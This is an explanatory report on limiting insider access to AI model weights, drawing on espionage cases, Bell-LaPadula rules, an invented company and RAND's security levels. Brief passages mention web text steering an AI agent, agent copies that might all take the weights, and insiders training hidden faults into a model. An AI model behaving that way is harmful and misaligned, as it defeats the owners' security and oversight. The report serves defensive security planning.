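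Ames began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet security service, in April 1985. On June 13 he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources of the CIA and the FBI. The Soviets arrested one agent after another and executed ten of the people the CIA lost. By the end of the year the CIA's Soviet division knew something was badly wrong.

In January 1986 the division sharply cut the number of people with access to its Soviet operations, and its new agents seemed to survive. Ames's departure from the division may explain some of the improvement, since he had left for full-time language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome in July 1986. The apparent success of the shorter access list also did harm, because some officials later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem.

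Investigators first blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had learned about several agents in training and fled the country in September 1985. They tested this explanation by comparing what he had known with what the KGB had found out. By mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 agents whom the Soviets had discovered. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more:

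16 − 3 − 7 = 6 agents whom Howard could not have betrayed.

Someone else or a technical breach had to account for those six. Investigators could reach this conclusion only because they could establish who had known what, which is much easier in an organization that records access.

The CIA was slow to turn the same method on its own staff. A four-person task force started work in October 1986 and asked which employees had had access to the lost cases, but it never drew up a formal list of suspects. The CIA and the FBI drew one up together in 1991. By August they had identified 198 CIA employees with access and picked 29 for priority attention. Members of the joint team admitted that picking the 29 was "more art than science". Some went by access, while others, who knew the people involved, went partly by whom they distrusted. Ames was on everyone's list, though some members found other colleagues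 more suspicious. The team's final report, in March 1993, had an appendix naming about 40 people with access, still including Ames.

Investigators then needed evidence from outside the list to identify Ames. In November 1989 a colleague had reported that Ames seemed far richer than before he went to Rome. The colleague also knew that Ames had known about the lost cases and that his wife's family was not wealthy. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The only investigator on the case left for a two-month training course, nobody took over, and he was given more urgent leads when he returned. The bank records that let the team match large deposits to Ames's meetings with a Soviet embassy official did not arrive until 1992. Ames had passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

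Ames also kept his access after he came under suspicion. In October 1990 he moved to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on nearly every American double-agent operation, and in 1991 he went back to the Soviet division for three months. When the FBI searched his office in June 1993, it found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his job. Agents arrested him in February 1994.

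The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the CIA restrict compartment access to officers who absolutely needed it and keep a detailed, automated record of the access it granted to each employee. It also wanted employees to report colleagues who sought secrets without an apparent reason. The automated record might have given investigators the 198 names in 1986, but it would not have stopped Ames's delivery of June 1985, because he had a real need to know about most of what he sold.

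### Edward Snowden and the two-person rule

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor's systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took a large number of documents on secret surveillance programs and gave them to journalists. His supporters consider him a whistleblower, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. At a hearing that June, Representative Dutch Ruppersberger asked the important question for access rules, which was how a 29-year-old systems administrator could reach such sensitive material and remove it without anyone noticing (*House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*, 2013).

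Part of the answer is that administrators keep servers running for many programs at once, so their accounts often have powers that ordinary readers lack, such as copying whole folders or changing who may open them. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, testified that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators with that level of authority in certain sections, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors. If a compartment's list has 50 names and 20 unlisted administrators can also open its files, 70 people have access, but an official who reviews the list will see only 50.

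Agencies had put so much on shared networks partly because they had been under pressure to share more since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Alexander reminded the committee that before the attacks, the government had failed to connect what its agencies separately knew.

At the hearing Alexander said the NSA was considering a two-person rule. Two people of comparable authority and experience would have to be present whenever anyone accessed highly sensitive data, even for maintenance, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. A month later he announced that the NSA was putting the rule into practice, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported. Bruce Schneier wrote in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that entering the server rooms now required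 a team of two. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix and that the change would take time.

Schneier cited an older precedent, the Navy's decision to put encryption keys under the control of two people after John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. Keys are a close parallel to model weights because in both cases the danger lies in holding a copy.

The two-person rule did not limit how many people had privileged access. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had planned after Snowden. The agency had introduced two-person controls at data centers and machine rooms, and a second login step for administrators. But Government Executive (2017) reported that it had not fully installed technology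 to monitor privileged users, had not effectively reduced their number, and had not cut the number of people authorized to transfer data.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported from the same audit that the NSA had reduced its number of system administrators. The two findings are consistent if, as is usual, administrators are only some of the people with privileged access to a network. The auditors checked whether the NSA had implemented its measures, which does not show whether those measures would have stopped Snowden.

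### Jack Teixeira

Airman First Class Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard on Cape Cod. He did not need to read intelligence to do this work, but the job required a Top Secret clearance with SCI eligibility and an account on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a network that carries information up to that level. Starting as early as February 2022, he posted classified information to a group on Discord, an online chat service, first as rewritten text and later as photographs of documents. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

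The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that some personnel confused access with need to know, thinking that a clearance and an account entitled them to examine anything they could find on the network. Computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but they do not need to read the intelligence on it.

The unit had added to the confusion by encouraging its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings on Cape Cod, so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings contained more highly classified information than anyone needed to understand the unit's mission, and they made it awkward to ask why a computer specialist was reading intelligence. Feynman's lecture to the technicians at Los Alamos had much the same purpose, but Oppenheimer had obtained permission for that one lecture,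 and the technicians needed to know what their numbers meant to spot errors and improve the method.

Colleagues noticed Teixeira's interest in intelligence four times. Someone saw him viewing it in the summer of 2022, and a colleague saw him taking notes from it in September. In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 someone saw him viewing intelligence again, although supervisors had twice ordered him to stop. The supervisors wrote memos but left his access in place. Three people knew they had a duty to report him but deliberately withheld some of what they knew, and security officials received only a heavily minimized account. The investigators concluded that a full report might have shortened the leak by several months. According to MeriTalk, they found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting secrets online.

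The investigators also criticized the usual practice of letting whoever holds the information decide who needs to know it. That works when an analyst has to ask a colleague for a folder, but on a network the reader can open the file without asking anyone. Under the rules for SCI, readers must now also acquire only what their duties require, but this does little to stop a reader who intends to leak. During night shifts, Teixeira's crew of three could have the whole facility to itself, and nobody monitored what its members printed.

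Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) adds that the wing's commander lost his post and that the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other organizations. Inspectors asked 199 members of the wing for their views, and 80 percent considered the security training ineffective. Without figures from a comparable unit that had no leak, it is impossible to tell whether this wing was unusually careless or fairly typical.

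### Approved people, administrators and the missing cases

In these cases, access lists most clearly helped after the damage was done. With 198 names, a small team could interview people and check files within a couple of years. The evidence that lists reduce the damage itself is weaker. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets crude sketches of bomb parts, while Fuchs gave them a detailed design. Greenglass had seen much less, but he also lacked the training to write notes like Fuchs's.

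Compartments offer less protection when the secret is a file of model weights. An agent in one of Groves's factories could betray one step of a process, but someone who can copy the full weights can give away the whole model. A company could still limit the damage by dividing the file so that no single person can reach all of it, though the machines that run the model must combine the parts.

Fuchs, Hall, Cairncross and Ames all had approval to see most of what they passed on, and a use for it in their work. A shorter access list would have excluded them only by chance or by stopping that work. The two-person rule is more promising against such people because it does not depend on judging any one of them correctly. It would have been unworkable for Ames, who read agent files all day as part of his job. But copying a complete set of weights is a much rarer task, so a company could require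 a second person for each copy without much extra work. The second person has to understand what the first is doing, and the rule fails if the two conspire.

Administrators need separate treatment because their access to a secret has little to do with their need to know it. An early example was George Koval, a Soviet agent and army technician at Oak Ridge, whose job checking radiation levels took him into many parts of a site where most employees saw only one. Snowden could reach material from many programs because he was a systems administrator. Teixeira's case was simpler because his ordinary account already let him open the intelligence he read. Ultra's liaison units came closest to a solution by putting the operators on the access list and under separate command. An AI company could go further by designing storage that administrators can maintain without being able to read the weights.

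Five cases cannot show how often compartments succeed or fail. Koval left for the Soviet Union in 1948, and the public heard of him only in 2007, when the Russian government honored him after his death. Hall and Cairncross also stayed out of public view for decades, and there may be others who remain unidentified. Successes are missing too, because a request that a security officer refuses, or a theft that someone decides is too risky, rarely leads to an inquiry. The record of insider cases at AI companies has the same gaps.

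The CIA knew it had a problem because its agents were disappearing. A company might get no such signal if someone copied its weights, because the original would still be on its servers, working normally. The thief could run the model on private machines for years. Unless the company logs every read of the file and someone examines the logs, never having discovered a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

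## Formal models: compartment rules applied to model weights

A log of who read the weights is useful only if the company has first decided which reads to allow and stated those rules precisely enough for a computer to enforce. The U.S. Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different clearances to share the same large computers. In 1973, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, developed a mathematical model to address it, and designers of classified computers still use that model as a starting point.

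### The Bell-LaPadula rule

Every person and every file has a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. Levels have an order, so let Unclassified be 0, Confidential 1, Secret 2 and Top Secret 3. Compartments have none. A person may read a file only if both of these hold:

level of the person ≥ level of the file

compartments of the person ⊇ compartments of the file

The sign ⊇ means "contains", so the person's set must include every compartment in the file's set.

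After Karen Holt, the invented Navy analyst, is read in to TALENT KEYHOLE (TK), her label is (3, {TK}). She asks for a report marked (2, {TK, SI}), which combines satellite photographs with intercepted messages; SI is the control system for communications intelligence. The first condition holds because 3 is at least 2. The second fails because her set lacks SI, so the computer refuses. If she were also read in to SI, her set would be {TK, SI} and the request would succeed.

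Bell and LaPadula added a rule for writing. Once Holt has opened a TK file, the programs she runs may write only to files with labels at least as restrictive as that file's. The rule guards against these programs more than against Holt herself. Suppose a colleague gives her a calendar program that secretly copies whatever she has open. It runs with her permissions, so without the rule it could put a satellite report in a folder that anyone can read. The model also has a table listing how each person may use each file. This table is the closest thing in the model to need to know.

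Suppose a company labels a model's weights (3, {WEIGHTS}) and connects the model to the public. The program that serves the model reads the weights and writes answers to customers with no clearance, so every answer breaks the writing rule. Bell and LaPadula foresaw programs that would have to do this and called them trusted, meaning that designers exempt them from the rule after checking that they release only what they should. A public chatbot needs this exemption for every answer, so the company's protection depends on the serving program.

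Each answer a model gives also reveals a little about its weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that researchers have extracted chunks of an OpenAI model by sending it ordinary queries, and that a rival can train a smaller model to mimic a larger one from its outputs. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, told the magazine that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract the weights. The reading rule can keep people away from the file, but limiting what leaks through the answers takes separate measures, such as caps on how much one customer can ask.

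### Four ways to run a classified computer

Defense officials sorted classified computers into four security modes by how much each machine's users had in common. Every mode required users to have signed nondisclosure agreements.

| Mode | Users have clearance for | Users have formal approval for | Users need to know | What keeps users apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Everything on the machine | Everything | Everything | Nothing has to; the lock on the room is enough |
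| System high | Everything | Everything | Some of it | Ordinary file permissions and users' own restraint |
| Compartmented | Everything | Some of it | Some of it | Software that separates compartments |
| Multilevel | Some of it | Some of it | Some of it | Software that separates both levels and compartments |

Toward the bottom of the table, people with more varied access rights can share a machine, and the software has to enforce more of the access rules. A dedicated machine can safely run poor software as long as guards keep unauthorized people out of the room. A flaw in a multilevel machine can show a Top Secret file to someone without Top Secret clearance. Multilevel machines proved so hard to build and certify that agencies often bought a separate computer for each level.

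A company that lets every engineer open every file on its research computers is running them in system-high mode. Jack Teixeira's network had the weakness of that mode, since his account gave him access to far more than his job required. A public chatbot is at the other extreme. Few people in the 1970s would have been willing to certify it, because its users have no clearance and the machine that answers them holds the model weights, the company's most valuable secret, in memory.

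The company could divide the work by mode, keeping the complete weights on a small system in dedicated mode, where everyone who can log in needs the file. Researchers, testers and customers would use other systems, which would send questions to the small one and get answers back through a narrow, heavily checked connection. Deciding who belongs on the small system is difficult because "read" is too broad a category of access for that decision.

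### Query, observe, modify, copy

In Bell and LaPadula's model, someone who needs a file usually needs to read it, but people who need model weights rarely need to read them. Nevo told AI Frontiers that a strict regime would mainly affect the small groups that work directly on the full frontier model. The access people want to the weights can be divided into four rights.

Someone with query access can send the model an input and get its output. Bell and LaPadula had a near equivalent in "execute" access, which lets a person run a program but not read or change it.

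The right to observe covers activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Scientists who study how a model reaches its conclusions need them, as do some testers, because activations can give evidence about the model's behavior that its text does not. A quota on recording makes the right much safer, because a model computes activations by multiplying inputs by weights, and someone with unlimited recordings could in time work out the weights.

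People with the right to modify can change the weights, usually by training the model further. They can do this without seeing the weights, by submitting a training job that loads the file, adjusts it and saves a new version in the same place. The main danger is sabotage, since an insider could train in a hidden fault. The original Bell-LaPadula rules would not stop this because they deal only with secrecy. The writing rule does keep a fine-tuned version, which is nearly a complete copy of the original, in the compartment, because whatever a job writes after reading the weights gets the same label.

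Anyone who can copy a model's weights can move them outside the company's control. On an ordinary computer, anyone who can read the weights can also copy them, because the operating system doesn't distinguish between a program that loads them to compute with them and one that loads them to save them elsewhere. A company that wants to allow reading without copying has to give read access to a small number of programs instead of to people.

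### One company, nine kinds of user

Larkfield is an invented AI company. At present, 1,000 people can access the storage that holds its best model, including 380 who work for other organizations. Its security chief sorts them into groups and gives each group only the rights its work requires. The last column gives the number of people who may start a copy with a second person's approval.

| Group | People | Query | See activations | Modify | May start a copy |
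|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, who run the first and largest training | 120 | Yes | Yes, during training runs | Through training jobs | 12 |
| Serving, who keep the model running for customers | 90 | Yes | For debugging, on test models | No | 14 |
| Fine-tuning, who adjust the trained model | 160 | Yes | Summaries only | Through approved jobs | 0 |
| Interpretability, who study how it works inside | 50 | Yes | Yes, with a quota | Temporary changes to a running model | 10 |
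| Evaluation, who test it | 140 | Yes | On request, for a named test | No | 0 |
| Administrators | 60 | As any employee | No | No | 14 |
| Cloud vendor staff | 80 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Outside partners | 300 | Yes, within limits | Case by case | No | 0 |
| Automated agents | Not people | For the assigned task | Only if a named person delegates it | By proposal, for a person to approve | 0 |

The number of people who can start a copy falls from 1,000 to 50, and everyone can still use the model for work. Most of the 50 prepare the file for use. The 12 in pretraining move finished checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the 14 in serving convert the weights into formats that run faster on new chips. Another 14 are administrators who hold recovery keys in case the storage system fails. The other 46 administrators maintain servers full of encrypted files that they can't open. They can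 fix a broken disk without gaining unlisted access to the compartment, which Edward Snowden's fellow administrators had.

Access is hardest to decide for the interpretability group. The security chief has decided that 40 of its 50 scientists can work from activations, while the other 10 need to study the weights themselves and do so on the small dedicated system. One of the 40 may discover halfway through a project that she needs the weights. She then has to make a case for access, as Holt did, and if the company has capped the access list with billets, she may have to wait for someone to leave it.

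Larkfield's agents are AI programs that carry out tasks without supervision at every step, often using the accounts of the employees who start them. For Bell and LaPadula, such an agent would be the calendar program again. It acts with someone's permissions, and a stranger's text on a web page could steer it. Larkfield can give each agent its own entry on the access list, with rights no wider than those that both the employee and the task have:

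rights of the agent = rights of the employee ∩ rights the task needs

∩ means "what the two have in common", so an interpretability scientist's agent that tidies spreadsheets has no access to activations, although the scientist does. Larkfield also does not let one agent approve another's request, because two copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake and so do not count as two people.

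### Putting a program on the list

The zero for cloud vendor staff depends on more than encrypting the weights in storage and in transit. A chip must decrypt the weights to multiply by them, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read them from its memory at that moment. Confidential computing reduces this risk with hardware features that let the chip reserve a protected region of memory, which even the machine's own operating system can't read.

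To use it, Larkfield's engineers write the serving program and two reviewers approve it. They compute a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and put the fingerprint on the access list. When a machine in the vendor's data center starts the program, the chip measures what it has loaded and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in, a step called remote attestation. A separate server, which Larkfield controls, verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint is on the list. If both checks pass, the server sends the decryption key for the weights directly into the protected region. The program then decrypts the weights and starts answering customers, while a vendor technician who logs in to the machine finds only encrypted memory.

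An entry on Larkfield's access list is now a piece of software. Unlike a person, it can't take a bribe or carry a drive home, and it does the same thing every time. The people who matter are those who can change the program or approve a new fingerprint, a much smaller group than those who keep the machines running. They should also be on the access list by name, since any of them might let through a program that writes the weights somewhere else. The fingerprint is evidence that the machine is running the approved program, but not that the reviewers were right to approve it.

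Larkfield must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on protected memory, particularly by people with physical access to the hardware. Engineers also can no longer look inside a machine that crashes. The method suits serving, where the program changes every few weeks, much better than research, where someone may rewrite the training code several times a day. Requiring two reviewers for each rewrite would either slow the research or lead reviewers to approve code without reading it.

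### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. The number is invented, and nobody knows the true one. If each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's, the chance that at least one of N people is willing is one minus the chance that all of them are honest:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

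For 1,000 names this gives 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent a year, and for 50 names about 0.5 percent. If the lists stay the same size, the totals over ten years are about 63 percent and 5 percent.

If a theft needs two willing people, the case with exactly one willing person also drops out:

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N − N × 0.0001 × (1 − 0.0001)^(N−1)

With 1,000 names on the list and two people required for each copy, the chance is about 0.5 percent, the same as with 50 names and no second person. A company that can't shorten its list could therefore get the same protection by requiring a second person. Doing both would lower the chance to about 1 in 80,000.

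That last figure is too good to be true, because willingness to steal spreads between people. John Walker, who sold the Navy's encryption keys, recruited his brother, his son and a friend. Suppose that a lone thief has a 10 percent chance of persuading the colleague whose approval is needed:

| Names on the list | One willing person is enough | Two needed, all independent | Two needed, thief recruits 10% of the time |
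|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.47% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0012% | 0.05% |

If a thief might recruit the second person, the two-person rule makes theft about 7 to 10 times less likely. Without recruitment, the rule made theft 20 times less likely for the long list and about 400 times less likely for the short one. The rule is still worth having, and Larkfield can make recruitment harder by letting the software choose the second person at random, so that a thief can't bring a friend, and by making it easy for the second person to report a strange request.

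Independence fails in other ways too. Layoffs can embitter a whole team in the same week. One flaw in the company's login system can give an outsider 30 accounts at once, even if none of their owners would steal anything. The assumption fails badly for automated agents, because whatever leads one copy to take the file would probably lead the others to take it too, so 1,000 copies are closer to one independent name than to 1,000.

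The formula also leaves out how a foreign intelligence service would react. A service that knows only 50 people can copy the weights can concentrate on those 50. If the risk for each of them rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the annual risk for the whole list rises from 0.5 percent to 4.9 percent, about half that of the 1,000-person list. A company therefore has a reason to keep the list secret and to watch the people on it more closely than it could watch 1,000.

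### Grimes's estimate of the leak rate

The physicist David Robert Grimes used real cases to estimate the chance that any one person would give a secret away, in place of the invented figure. His paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) examined how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. He used three secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency surveillance program that Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. From the number of people who might have known and the years before exposure, he estimated a minimum chance of about 4 in a million per person per year.

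With a fixed group, his formula is close to the one above:

chance of exposure after t years = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here p is the yearly risk per person, N is the number of people, and e is about 2.718. At his rate, the chance of a leak in a year would be 0.4 percent with 1,000 people and 0.02 percent with 50. Both figures are less than a twentieth of Larkfield's.

Critics on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, objected that he had studied only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones still hidden. They also pointed to Bletchley Park, which kept its secret far longer than his calculation predicted. The first objection is stronger, because including secrets that lasted would have lowered his rate. Even at his rate, 10,000 people would have roughly a 30 percent chance of keeping quiet for 30 years, so the silence about Ultra was lucky but plausible.

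His count of people biases the estimate in the opposite direction. For the surveillance program he used up to 30,000, about the agency's entire staff, though far fewer can have known about it. If only 3,000 did, the same single leak implies a leak rate ten times higher. The formula also fails when the group shrinks as members die, because the calculated chance that the secret has already come out then falls over time, which is impossible.

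The leaks Grimes counted were also public. John Cairncross passed Ultra messages to the Soviets during the war, yet by Grimes's measure the secret was still safe. Someone who steals weights would usually want the theft to stay secret too. Grimes's rate may be informative about whistleblowers, but it is a poor guide to thieves, and a company would do better to test its plans against several assumed rates than to rely on his.

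### Twenty-two hours for a terabyte

All these figures concern willingness. A willing person still has to get the file out, and its size gives a company a second chance to stop them. A terabyte is 8,000,000,000,000 bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits, or 100,000,000 bits, a second:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, the same file takes about 13 minutes. Copying terabytes of weights is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, as AI Frontiers put it, so the company has to limit transfer speeds.

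A limit on outgoing traffic is practical because text answers are small. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a service that wrote a million tokens a second would send about 32 megabits a second before overhead, well under a 100-megabit cap. A company could set the cap where the machines that hold weights connect to everything else, including its own office network. The security team would then have most of a day to notice a transfer running at full speed. Images and video take far more data, so a company that sells them can't set the cap as low.

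A thief using one percent of the connection could copy the weights in about three months. The company therefore needs to cap the total data each account and destination may receive, as well as the transfer speed. A thief could also store each weight less precisely, which would shrink the file by half or more and make the model slightly worse. These caps don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so rules on portable drives, which special access programs log and inventory individually, matter at least as much.

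Larkfield sometimes has to move the weights itself, for example when it opens a new data center. It could schedule these transfers, require two people to approve each one, and lift the cap only for the scheduled destination and hours, so that an unscheduled transfer would stand out.

### When the government can classify privately made weights

A company can impose all of this on itself. Government classification would ordinarily not apply to its weights, as section 1 explained, because the president's order covers only the government's own information and information others produce for it. The order also requires an official with the authority to classify to place the information in one of eight subject categories and identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

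Model weights could easily fit a classification category and meet the damage test. The Obama administration's executive order lists scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security among the categories, along with the capabilities of systems. But an agency's interest in a private file doesn't give it control, which the order defines as the originating agency's authority to regulate access.

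The order could cover a model in two ways. A company might train it under a defense contract, producing the weights for the government. Or an agency might take a commercial model and train it further on intelligence reports, and the resulting version could reveal their contents. In either case, the company's ordinary product would not be covered. Contractors, licensees and grantees who create something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The Obama administration also barred officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic research not clearly related to national security. Classification normally ends after 10 years, or 25 at most, both of which are long periods in AI development.

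Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that information is classified only when someone decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is Restricted Data unless officials have removed it from that category. Lawyers call such data "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the category includes data the government neither owns nor paid for, such as academic work.

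A model might be able to produce a nuclear bomb design, even though its weights are not one. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. If so, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the outputs. It is much less clear that the weights themselves would become Restricted Data, or that everyone who handled them would then need a clearance. The law's criminal penalties depend on intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

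The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional. It might have done so after the government went to court in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case first. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a draft treaty article that would restrict research on AI algorithms and hardware, recounts the case and uses the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

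The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also reaches private work. If an agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for a year at a time, and the inventor may claim compensation. Congress first gave the office a similar power in 1917. But an order covers only an invention described in a patent application. Companies have little reason to seek a patent on a file of weights, because a patent requires disclosure and the file is worth most while it is secret. A new training method might well be patentable, but the law does not apply if the inventor keeps the method as a trade secret instead of filing an application.

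Mark and Scher conclude that the government has no standing authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. They also doubt that the president could use the Defense Production Act instead, because that law is meant to secure supplies of scarce goods and weights can be copied at will. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and both call research classification a sound policy, so they have no motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

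Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a reader. They rely on a 1990s encryption case that is not binding precedent, so a court could decide otherwise. If they are right, a law limiting who may hold weights would face a less demanding legal test than a ban on publishing a training method, which would be a prior restraint. Courts allow prior restraints only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

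In a speech on June 30, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*), a comparison the press reported in July. The prepared text, which the agency posted on July 16, contains no proposal to classify models or to extend the Atomic Energy Act to them. Most of it is about how the CIA buys and uses technology.

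The government had already used a different tool, export controls. On June 12 the Commerce Secretary issued a directive ordering Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company suspended access for all its customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. The order is a crude access rule. It excludes people by nationality, which the Defense Department doesn't let its own security officers use as the sole basis of a risk assessment, and it doesn't restrict access for any American.

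Executive Order 14409, also from June, does involve secrets. Under it, developers may let the government examine a model before release, an arrangement the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes as voluntary, with no mandatory licensing. Officials use a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones qualify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reported that the White House meant to keep the whole framework secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unpublished in mid-October. The government has classified its test, but the company still owns the weights and chooses who can copy them.

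Other 2026 proposals borrow from nuclear law but not its secrecy rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside companies. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) announces a bill under which the national laboratories would test advanced AI for nuclear risks, such as whether it will produce sensitive nuclear information. Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses weights most directly, since it counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident.

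## Expert judgment: RAND's security levels for weights and for research secrets

The security a company needs to protect its model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Measures that stop a hobbyist would barely slow a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection that would probably stop the corresponding class. People who work on protecting weights now commonly refer to this scale.

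### Five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, and four had done so earlier. The others were security specialists from government and industry, including two experts on insider threats. With the experts' help, the researchers estimated which of 38 methods of stealing weights each class of attacker could carry out, and then listed the measures a company would need at each security level.

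| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What it adds on access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic password rules and access management |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | All copies on a limited number of monitored servers, none on laptops |
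| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with little money but real access | Fewer authorized people, an interface that resists copying, more than one approver for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests of employees |
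| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND is less confident about the highest level. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

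At SL2, the main step is to bring all copies of the weights together, because a company can't control who opens a copy it has lost track of. RAND's researchers warn that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a short access list won't protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on a test server.

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. RAND's researchers name insiders as one of the biggest risks that remain for a company at SL2. To reach SL3, the company reduces the number of people with authorized access and has those who keep it work through interfaces designed to resist copying. It also starts an insider threat program, in which staff look for signs that an employee may be stealing secrets. Outside testers act as a dishonest employee to see how far one could get.

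RAND's SL3 insider is a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher acting with few resources. Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames each had the backing of a state intelligence service, so a company that worries about someone like them has to plan for SL4 or SL5.

At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and protects its access logs in hardware, so that someone who controls the software can't quietly edit them. It also vets investors and others with influence over the company, who could press for changes to an access list even if they never appear on it.

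At SL5, nobody may access the weights alone. RAND's researchers also call for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information and SCI, and for encryption keys that nobody can recover. Larkfield, the invented company in section 4, gave 14 administrators recovery keys in case its storage failed. Under SL5 it would have to eliminate those keys and accept that losing the ordinary ones could mean losing the model. In 2024 RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Serving customers at that level would require further research, because the weights could not then stay on a completely isolated network.

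The experts disagreed most about the number of authorized people. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the list drastically, for example to "the low tens", which would rule out even Larkfield's 50. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's researchers think better interfaces would ease the conflict. The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Supporters thought it a very useful safeguard that would barely inconvenience legitimate users, while opponents thought it both ineffective and disruptive.

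The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as a compromise between these views.

### What the SL5 Task Force added

RAND asked for protection equivalent to Top Secret and SCI without explaining how a company that can't run government investigations would vet its staff. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, has tried to fill that gap. It aims to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

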